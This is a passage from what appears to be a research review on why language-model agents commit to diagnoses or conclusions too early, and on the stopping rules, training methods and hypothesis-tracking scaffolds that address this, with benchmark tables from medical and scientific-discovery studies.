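| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.5% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 86.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gain, but 37.5 of the 49 points came from the procedure alone, which mainly made Claude answer more often rather than wait longer. Over the full benchmark, its premature answers hardly changed. The 51.1 points therefore come mainly from correcting its tendency to wait too long.

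For the other four models, the procedure alone made results slightly worse, and most of the improvement came from the wiki. Removing the wiki from the complete scaffold lowered the five models' scores by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the witness lowered them by 3.5 to 9.0 points.

The effects of knowledge and timing are hard to separate here, because the wiki also delayed the models' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered prematurely in 71.0% of cases with the procedure only, 63.0% with the witness, and 24.0% with the wiki. A model that has read which finding separates two diseases can presumably detect that it doesn't have that finding yet. This fits the idea that models answer early because they fail to detect what is missing.

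But part of the effect seems to arise because extra reading of any kind delays models' answers. When Feng and colleagues supplied random wiki pages, Qwen3.8-27B's premature wrong answers fell from 26.0% of cases to 12.5%, and three other models showed the same pattern. Accuracy rose by only one point. Relevant pages helped more, and rearranging them to contrast the candidates added another 4 to 6 points.

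DiagnosisArena, a set of multiple-choice diagnostic questions, presents each case in full, so timing plays no role. On it, the wiki without the witness raised accuracy by 1.6 to 10.7 points. Taking the most common of six answers raised it by at most 3.9 points, so the extra computation doesn't explain the wiki's gain. A good part of the scaffold's benefit in MedEVM is therefore probably due simply to medical knowledge. That knowledge comes from published case reports, as do MedEVM's cases, so it may help less with ordinary patients.

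Adding the witness on DiagnosisArena lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 7.8 points. All the evidence was already available, so the witness could only block answers, and it blocked some correct ones.

### Rules for when to stop

Statisticians have had a stopping rule for the simplest version of this problem since the 1940s, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' decisions auditable, adopts it as a stopping condition. The investigator multiplies the likelihood ratios of the findings so far, A against B, and stops when the product crosses one of two limits:

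accept A if the product ≥ (1 − β) / α

accept B if the product ≤ β / (1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable chance of choosing A when B is true, and β is the acceptable chance of choosing B when A is true. With both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. If every finding is three times as probable under the hypothesis it favors as under the other, the investigator needs three more findings for one hypothesis than for the other, since 3 × 3 = 9 falls short of 19 and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 exceeds it. For two hypotheses and findings that are independent given the hypothesis, no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer findings on average. In the worked example, the product after both findings is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which lies between the limits, so the investigator should keep testing.

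The rule depends on correct likelihoods, which language models estimate poorly. With reasoning mode on, the Qwen models in MedEVM gave mostly wrong diagnoses, but with such high confidence that most of the diagnoses would have passed a 95% threshold. *EviDx* (2026), a scaffold for diagnosis, accordingly treats confidence and sufficient evidence as separate requirements for stopping.

Other scaffolds put the same idea into fixed rules. *HESP* (2026), which investigates security alerts, accepts a cause only if its score is at least 0.8 and the agent cites a current observation that supports it. It rejects a verdict reached purely by elimination, whereas MedEVM defines evidence as sufficient when it eliminates the alternatives. *HESP*'s rule is safer when the true cause might not be on the list of candidates, as in most real investigations. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) uses no confidence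 threshold. Its agents stop when they agree and no concrete rival explanation remains, or when they run out of useful questions or reach the question limit.

Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, add the option of handing the patient to a doctor. They used the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, and a small Qwen model that proposed a diagnosis and the next test at each stage. A separate statistical model estimated the risk that the current diagnosis was wrong. If the risk was low enough, the program accepted the diagnosis. Otherwise it ran the next test, and after a set number of stages it deferred to a doctor. Wu and Rus looked for the cheapest policy that met two conditions:

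share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong ≤ 25%

share of patients who get a diagnosis ≥ 70%

Without the second condition, a policy could meet the first by deferring nearly everyone.

When the language model decided when to stop, it diagnosed every patient and was wrong 30.8% of the time. With the new rule, it diagnosed 78.8% of patients and was wrong in 16.9% of those cases. Out of every 100 patients, wrong diagnoses fell from about 31 to 13, while correct ones fell only from about 69 to 66. The model also ordered fewer tests with the rule, 0.68 per patient instead of 1.53.

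Most of that came from deferring in the right cases. A policy that ordered no tests diagnosed 85.0% of patients, with an error rate of 20.2%. The model's error rate was 28.3% from the patient's history alone and rose to 34.3% when it had to continue through the full set of tests. The records lacked many test results and the model was small, so a better one might have used the tests well. Wu and Rus call their results exploratory because they had seen the evaluation data during development.

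### Training a model to stop

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, trained a model on investigations that sometimes have no answer. Their cases come from reports on transport accidents, vehicle defects and chemical incidents, and from server faults. The model requests evidence over up to 15 turns, then either closes the case or leaves it open and lists the missing evidence. In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees, and a later test found a weak cylinder. The official report left the cause undetermined because nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were missing, but the untrained model gave engine failure as the cause.

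The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 545 example investigations, then trained it further, rewarding it only for correctly deciding whether to close a case. The last column of the table shows how much less often the model closed the case when the researchers removed the evidence a conclusion rested on than when they removed the same amount of other evidence.

| Model | Closed cases with a known cause | Left undetermined cases open | Overstated the evidence | Drop in closing without the key evidence |
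|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81.2% | 18.7% | 97% | 5.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 58.5% | 91% | 7.2 points |
| Fine-tuned | 44.9% | 93.5% | 35% | 26.1 points |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded | 81.2% | 85.4% | 38% | 15.9 points |

Fine-tuning made the model respond to evidence but also made it far too reluctant to close. The reward fixed the reluctance but made the model somewhat less responsive to evidence. The figures warrant caution because there are only 64 test cases, and guessing from the type of report alone would work about as well overall as the final model's decisions. When Bi and colleagues compared cases from the same source, where such guessing gives 50%, the final model scored 74.1%.

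The choice of examples and rewards mattered a lot. Without examples of unresolved cases, the model never left a case open. When the reward also included a language model's rating of the written conclusion, the model closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed. A model that other researchers had trained to abstain on single questions also did badly, and 44% of its investigations ended with no verdict either way.

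The rewards that Li and colleagues gave for declining unsolvable tasks transferred better. Averaged over four kinds of task, these rewards raised the share of unsolvable tasks that Qwen3-8B declined from 33.5% to 73.4%, and the share of its single-message accuracy that it kept in conversation from 62.6% to 75.1%. Its accuracy on database queries in conversation rose from 46.1% to 63.2%, although it had trained only on maths and coding. Training the model to copy a stronger model's answers made it decline more often but barely improved its accuracy in conversation.

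*CaRT* teaches a model when to stop asking questions by training it on pairs of nearly identical conversations, only one of which contains enough information to answer. Each conversation comes with a written reason for stopping or continuing. The pairs should keep the model from learning a shortcut such as "stop after six questions".

### The costs of delay

MedEVM does not penalize waiting, so it understates the downside of delay. EVD-Harness can call the model up to three times in a turn, for the proposal, the witness and the corrected quotation. Longer searches can also bring no benefit, as when the small agents with the broken search tool used up a doubled budget without gain. Zhang and colleagues found that a scaffold rule that ended the search based on the agent's own judgments stopped at the same point under either budget, but collecting those judgments took three to five extra calls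 per question.

A check can also stop a model from ever answering. Without the wiki, adding the witness raised the share of cases Claude Opus 4.8 left unanswered from 12.5% to 22.0%, and the share also rose in the other four models. *Evidence-Grounded Iterative Reasoning for the Diagnosis of Diffuse Cystic Lung Diseases* (2026) guards against this with a two-round limit. Its program accepts a diagnosis only if a scan finding supports it, some evidence bears on the comparison with the runner-up, the evidence does not favour the runner-up, and the top two diagnoses have kept their ranks since the last round. If these conditions are still unmet after two rounds, the program reports the leading diagnosis and marks it as uncertain.

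Urgent patients are the hardest case for any rule that only lets a model wait or answer. One adversarial query from the safety-prompt study describes a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asks for discharge notes with antibiotics and a check-up the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan under both prompts. Waiting for more evidence before objecting would leave the child in the same danger, because the safe response is to call for a surgeon now, while the diagnosis is likely but unconfirmed.

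Braitsch and colleagues report that, in one of the blood cancer cases, Kimi K2 Thinking immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia. It ordered fluids and a drug to raise the blood pressure, but no blood tests, and so missed an acute leukaemia. Withholding fluids until the diagnosis was certain could have killed the patient. But the model could have ordered a blood count in the same step as the treatment, and the count would have revealed the leukaemia. To do this, a model needs to require less certainty for starting treatment than for settling on a diagnosis.

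## Remedies that keep rival hypotheses in view

Making a model wait helps little if it uses the extra turns for uninformative tests. Some developers therefore change what the model keeps track of as well as when it may answer. MAI-DxO takes a simple approach, keeping a ranked list of three diagnoses. More elaborate systems store several hypotheses, each with a probability, and use the differences between their predictions to choose the next test.

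### A population of weighted hypotheses

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, built a system of this kind to model how children solve a puzzle. The children had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher told them that each key opens the box of the same colour, and showed them the red key opening the red box. But the real rule is that the number on the key must match the number of shapes on the box. The red key worked only because it had a 1 on it and the red box had one moon. Of 100 children aged 7 to 10, 66% opened every box, but only 15% then applied the number rule to new boxes.

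The system keeps a small set of hypotheses, each with a weight that represents its probability. In one version a language model writes each hypothesis as a short program that predicts whether a given key will open a given box. The method has four steps:

1. Propose. The language model writes several candidate rules from a description of the puzzle.
2. Weight. After each attempt, the system updates all the weights by Bayes' rule.
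3. Resample. When a few rules hold most of the weight, the system drops weak rules, copies strong ones and brings in new proposals. (The language-model version simply rewrites the worst-fitting rule after every attempt.)
4. Choose a test. The system picks the key and box whose result it expects to change the weights most.

The locks are unreliable, so the right key sometimes fails. The system gives success a probability of ρ if a rule predicts that a key will work, and zero if the rule predicts failure. The example in the table uses invented starting weights and ρ = 0.8. The white key has a 7, the white box has four diamonds, and the pink box has two clouds.

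| Rule | Starting weight | White key fails on white box | It fails again | Key number 2 opens pink box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the colour | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Match the number | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Match the shape | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0 |

One failure makes the colour rule less likely but doesn't eliminate it, because the lock may have been stiff. Repeating the teacher's demonstration would not have distinguished the colour rule from the number rule, since both predict that the red key opens the red box.

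The system resamples when 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + ...), where the w's are the rules' weights, falls below half the number of rules, as it does in the last column. This figure equals the number of rules when all have the same weight, and 1 when a single rule has all the weight. After resampling, a discarded rule can return only if the language model proposes it again.

Weighting hypotheses also can't help if the right rule isn't among them. DeepSeek V3.2 kept ten hypotheses and consistently failed to find the number rule, even when the prompt described every box in full.

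### What a single hypothesis loses

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to scientific experiments. The system stores several structural causal models. Each specifies which quantities affect which others, any hidden factors, and the equations that connect them, so it makes a definite prediction about any experiment.

The agent looks for an experiment for which the causal models predict different results, and records each prediction before running it. When a prediction is wrong, the agent describes the pattern in the errors and makes the smallest change to the model that could account for it, preferring to adjust a number or an equation before adding a new cause. It discards a revised model that fits the new result but contradicts an earlier one. In one simulated world, the agent began with a force that weakened in proportion to distance. Its predictions were too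 high at intermediate distances, so it added a factor that weakened the force further. It later corrected the remaining errors at short range and arrived at the true law.

Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM on DiscoverPhysics, a set of simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. They compared it with an ordinary agent that had the same language model and the same budget of experiments, though EvoSCM presumably needed more computation to revise several models each round. With GPT-5.5, 56.4% of single attempts succeeded using EvoSCM, compared with 7.3% using the ordinary agent. The table shows how well the agent explained each world and how far off its predictions were.

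| GPT-5.5 with | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 51.6% | 0.0283 |
| EvoSCM, one hypothesis | 63.3% | 0.0068 |
| EvoSCM, four hypotheses | 74.9% | 0.0003 |
| EvoSCM, six hypotheses (the standard version) | 75.1% | 0.0003 |
| EvoSCM, eight hypotheses | 75.0% | 0.0003 |
| Standard version, but random experiments | 47.5% | 0.1050 |
| Standard version, but hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48.2% | 0.0782 |

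Keeping a single hypothesis loses about half of the gain in explanation and makes the prediction error roughly 26 times as large as keeping four. Part of that loss probably comes from the choice of experiments, because an agent with one hypothesis can't look for experiments on which its hypotheses disagree. Choosing experiments at random eliminated the entire gain, even though the agent still had six hypotheses. The comparison is harsh because the ordinary agent chose its own experiments, but it suggests that rival hypotheses are useful largely because they help the agent choose what to test.

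A strong model can sometimes succeed with a single hypothesis. Qin and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could open all the boxes with one, which it rewrote after reading the record of its attempts. A model that can easily think up a new rule when the old one fails has less need to store a rival. But opening the boxes is easier than finding the rule, and one of GPT-5.2's final programs still used colour whenever a key had no number. GPT-5.5, a later model, clearly benefited from several hypotheses on the harder physics problems.

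### Written records of belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, designed for research agents. The protocol keeps a permanent file on every hypothesis, with a statement of the hypothesis, the agent's current probability for it, its origin, and a log of everything that has happened to it. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below, and it must give a reason for shelving one in between.

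Takahara and Mizoguchi gave agents open questions about which crystal structures a simulation program favours and why. In one case, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Those two failures redirected the search towards an exception that became part of the final rule.

The protocol's measured benefit is to the agent's procedure, not its accuracy. Takahara and Mizoguchi ran two agents three times each on one question, using the same model and computing tools. One agent used the protocol, and the other planned its work in the usual way. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. With the protocol, evidence led directly to a belief update 78% of the time. The comparison is biased toward the protocol because only the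 agent using it had a tool for recording beliefs. The planning agent may have changed its beliefs without recording it.

Worryingly, every hypothesis in the record that began with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two explanations: either the agent was confident only when it should have been, or it did not test those hypotheses hard enough. The way it merged hypotheses makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Merged hypotheses started at an average probability of 0.81, already above the threshold for support, so they could end up supported even if new evidence barely changed their probability.

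Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, arranges hypotheses in a tree and labels every experiment as supporting, conflicting with or neutral towards each hypothesis. When a new hypothesis develops from an old one, the tree records which conflicts it resolves and which earlier results it no longer explains. The tree also shows which questions no hypothesis answers.

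After each new experiment or hypothesis, EpiCompass checks the hypotheses against all the results so far, and the language model then redistributes its belief among them. To propose a new hypothesis, the model writes four candidates and picks one. When the model first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole tree, and the model can confirm the answer, change it or run any experiments it has left.

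The table compares EpiCompass with three other methods under the same limits on experiments. ReAct is a basic loop of reasoning and action. Hypothesis Search also writes four candidate hypotheses and picks one, but it keeps no record of beliefs. Popper tries to falsify the agent's hypothesis before the agent submits it. The agent must find altered physical laws in NewtonBench and the rate laws of enzyme reactions in the chemistry problems.

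| Correct answers | NewtonBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | NewtonBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Chemistry, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chemistry, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.6% | 37.7% | 64.2% | 87.7% |
| Hypothesis Search | 49.9% | 40.3% | 61.7% | 80.2% |
| Popper | 53.7% | 44.2% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| EpiCompass | 60.9% | 53.0% | 79.0% | 90.1% |

The fairest comparison is with Hypothesis Search, because it shows that writing more candidate hypotheses is not enough. EpiCompass also used about half as many recorded tokens (the units of text that models process) as Hypothesis Search on NewtonBench with Flash-Lite. Its lead over ReAct in the last column is small. The chemistry percentages are consistent with 81 runs, which would make the difference two answers.

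Yu and colleagues also counted how often an agent recognised conflicting evidence and still failed to revise its belief, which is close to what went wrong in the vasculitis case. With Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, this happened in 15.7% of runs with ReAct and 9.5% with EpiCompass. Claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. Overly narrow exploration fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%, although it is the fault that a list of open questions ought to help with most.

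### Undoing only what depended on a mistake

Changing a belief does not automatically change the decisions based on it. If the doctors in the vasculitis case had dropped that diagnosis after a scan, they would also have had to reconsider the immune-suppressing treatment, but not the scan results or the patient's history.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (*DEEPREWIND*, 2026) built a scaffold that tracks such dependencies for agents that research questions on the web and write reports. It stores a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, plans and draft passages, with links such as "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on". Before the agent commits to a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the commitment would change the graph. The scaffold then combines three scores between 0 and 1: how much the commitment would narrow the remaining hypotheses, how much contrary evidence it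 would override, and how much work it would take to undo.

risk = average of the three scores × (1 − chance that later research would expose a mistake)

The scaffold blocks the commitment if the risk exceeds 0.35. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.8. If later research has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake, the risk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the agent must keep investigating. If the agent has already planned a search that raises this chance to 70%, the risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and it may go ahead. A doctor who begins treatment on a provisional diagnosis and books a follow-up scan relies on the same principle.

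After a commitment, the scaffold checks for reliable evidence against the claim. If it finds any and belief in the claim falls below 0.5, it withdraws the commitment and any justification used only for it. It also marks as out of date the plans and draft passages that depended on the claim, but does not change findings that have independent support.

Abaskohi and colleagues count a commitment as premature if evidence found later in the same run invalidates it. They kept the underlying agent the same and removed parts of the scaffold to see what each contributed. The results are for GPT-4o. Recall, measured on one of the two benchmarks, is the share of expected findings that appeared in the reports.

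| Version | Premature commitments | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Graph recorded but not used | 31.5% | 16.3% |
| Risks predicted but not acted on | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| Undoing only | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Blocking only | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Blocking and undoing | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Keeping a record made almost no difference by itself. Most of the improvement came from blocking risky commitments. Undoing commitments raised recall somewhat but could hardly lower the premature share, because a commitment that the scaffold later withdraws still counts as premature. The full system increased running time by 14%.

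The drop in premature commitments probably overstates the improvement. A false claim counts only if the agent finds evidence against it, and the scaffold and the measure used to evaluate it calculate belief in a claim with the same formula. The gain in recall is independent of both problems but much smaller, averaging 3.6 percentage points across four models and two benchmarks. A further test, with evidence for a claim planted at the start, supports the main result. GPT-4o avoided adopting the claim without independent support in 43.8% of ordinary runs and 72.4% of runs with the scaffold.

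### Prompts that encourage disconfirming tests

Telling the model how to choose its tests takes far fewer resources. Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models two instructions that had helped people with Wason's number task. Think-in-Opposites has the model pick a property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. After testing three even numbers, for example, it might try three odd ones. Dual-Goal has the model look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, with results labeled "DAX" and "MED" instead of "yes" and "no".

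The paper's headline result, an increase in success from 42% to 56%, matches the average for the six set-ups with reasoning mode on. Across the five set-ups without reasoning, average success rose only from about 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Qwen3-32B without reasoning dropped from 33% to 10% with Dual-Goal, perhaps because it could not keep track of two rules.

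With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 61% with Think-in-Opposites, and its ratio of tests that went against its current guess to tests that fit it rose from 0.14 to 0.54. In QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, the success rate rose from 50% to 59%, but the ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. Think-in-Opposites may therefore help partly by making the tests more varied, whether or not they go against the current guess.

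The instruction also helped in the machine game, where it raised the share of games that Qwen3-32B solved with reasoning from 57% to 86%. Without reasoning, the same model did slightly worse when given the instruction.

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests the models had chosen under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, so that they would no longer need it. The trained models improved on new number rules and on the machine game, but on the machine game they did worse than untrained models given the instruction.

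The training may also have carried over to mathematics. The models attempted competition problems and could retry up to five times after being told that their answer was wrong. The trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, and 40% of a harder set, while the untrained one solved 33% and 30%. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were small enough to be chance. These problems test whether a model abandons an approach after being told that it has failed, but a doctor seldom gets such a clear signal and has to notice the failure from the evidence.

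### Training on whole consultations

Most medical training data present a complete case and ask for the diagnosis. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, instead turned 2,896 published case reports into exercises in which a model sees the initial findings, orders tests and updates its list of diagnoses. Stronger models worked through the exercises, and the researchers filtered the resulting records. If the leading diagnosis had drifted further from the correct one than the first guess was, they cut off the end of the record. They also removed steps in which the tests had little to do with the diagnoses that the model then added or dropped. They measured both the drift and the relevance of the tests by distance on maps of medical knowledge that link diseases and tests.

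An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these records improved from 51% to 74% accuracy on one benchmark and from 46% to 69% on a set of rare diseases. On the first benchmark, it also ordered 58% of the recommended tests, up from 36%, which suggests it gathered more of the right information. But a model could order better tests and still settle on a diagnosis too early, so neither the accuracy gains nor the better test choices show that premature commitment became less common.

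Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, make the stronger claim that their training reduces premature closure. They trained Gemini 3.5 Flash with reinforcement learning in simulated consultations of up to 60 messages, rewarding it for the quality of the whole consultation. Some of the simulated patients are designed to be difficult. One, a woman with swollen lips, believes she has an allergy and mentions taking "a blood pressure pill". Some blood pressure drugs can cause this kind of swelling, but she names the pill only if asked directly, and a model that has already accepted the allergy has no reason to ask.

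With such patients, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, and the model missed 31% fewer red flags (signs of a dangerous condition). Clinicians who compared the models on 97 cases, without knowing which was which, judged the trained model's information-gathering more complete 90.7% of the time. Together, these results are stronger evidence of reduced premature closure than the accuracy gain alone. But a model can miss a red flag for other reasons, such as not recognising its importance, and the reward also covered communication, treatment and documentation. The paper's summary reports only "consistent directional improvements" on two outside benchmarks that expose premature closure.

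Other work treats stopping sooner as an advantage. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) raised accuracy from 87.9% to 93.0% by training a planner to choose more informative steps, and counted how many steps the planner took before ending each case. Stopping before the decisive evidence arrives is premature rather than efficient, and detecting it requires a marked boundary like the one in MedEVM.

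### How much a scaffold can change

The gains from EvoSCM and EpiCompass appear to contradict the trace analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues, in which the scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in agents' success. They concluded that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the reasoning failures they observed.

Their 1.5% figure comes from comparing two general-purpose scaffolds. In ReAct, the agent writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, while in the other it makes the calls in a structured format. The tasks were otherwise the same. Neither scaffold stored hypotheses, compared them or required the agent to respond to a contradiction, so it is not surprising that changing the format of tool calls made little difference.

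The share of score variation that scaffolds account for also depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Suppose three models average 30, 50 and 70 points, and one scaffold raises every score by 2 points while another lowers every score by 2. The variance between models is about 267 and the variance between scaffolds is 4, so scaffolds account for 1.5% of the total. If the scaffolds instead raised and lowered scores by 12 points, a gap of 24 points, they would account for 35% with the same models. The gap between EvoSCM and the ordinary agent on DiscoverPhysics was about that large, at 23 points with GPT-5.5 and 25 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 with EvoSCM scored 65.3%, well above GPT-5.5 without it.

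Ríos-García and colleagues also point to their experiment with partial records of successful runs, which they regard as an extreme form of scaffolding. In the hypothesis-driven tasks, only nearly complete records helped. But a partial record supplies good early steps and doesn't check the later ones. EpiCompass repeats its check after every experiment, and it made agents less likely to keep a belief they had identified as conflicting with the evidence. This is direct evidence against the claim that scaffolds cannot repair such failures, though it comes from the scaffold's developers and from different tasks and models.

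Whether a scaffold helps depends on its type, and tracking ideas in some form is not enough. Zhao and colleagues also tried four other methods on DiscoverPhysics, including one that evolves scientific principles by reducing uncertainty, and with GPT-5.5 none of them gave better explanations than the ordinary agent.

Ríos-García and colleagues' claim that the underlying model is important is better supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi found that more capable models made fuller use of their protocol. A scaffold can require a model to choose between rival explanations, but the model still has to think of them and judge the evidence. Even with EpiCompass, about one run in ten ended with the agent recognising a conflict and not acting on it.
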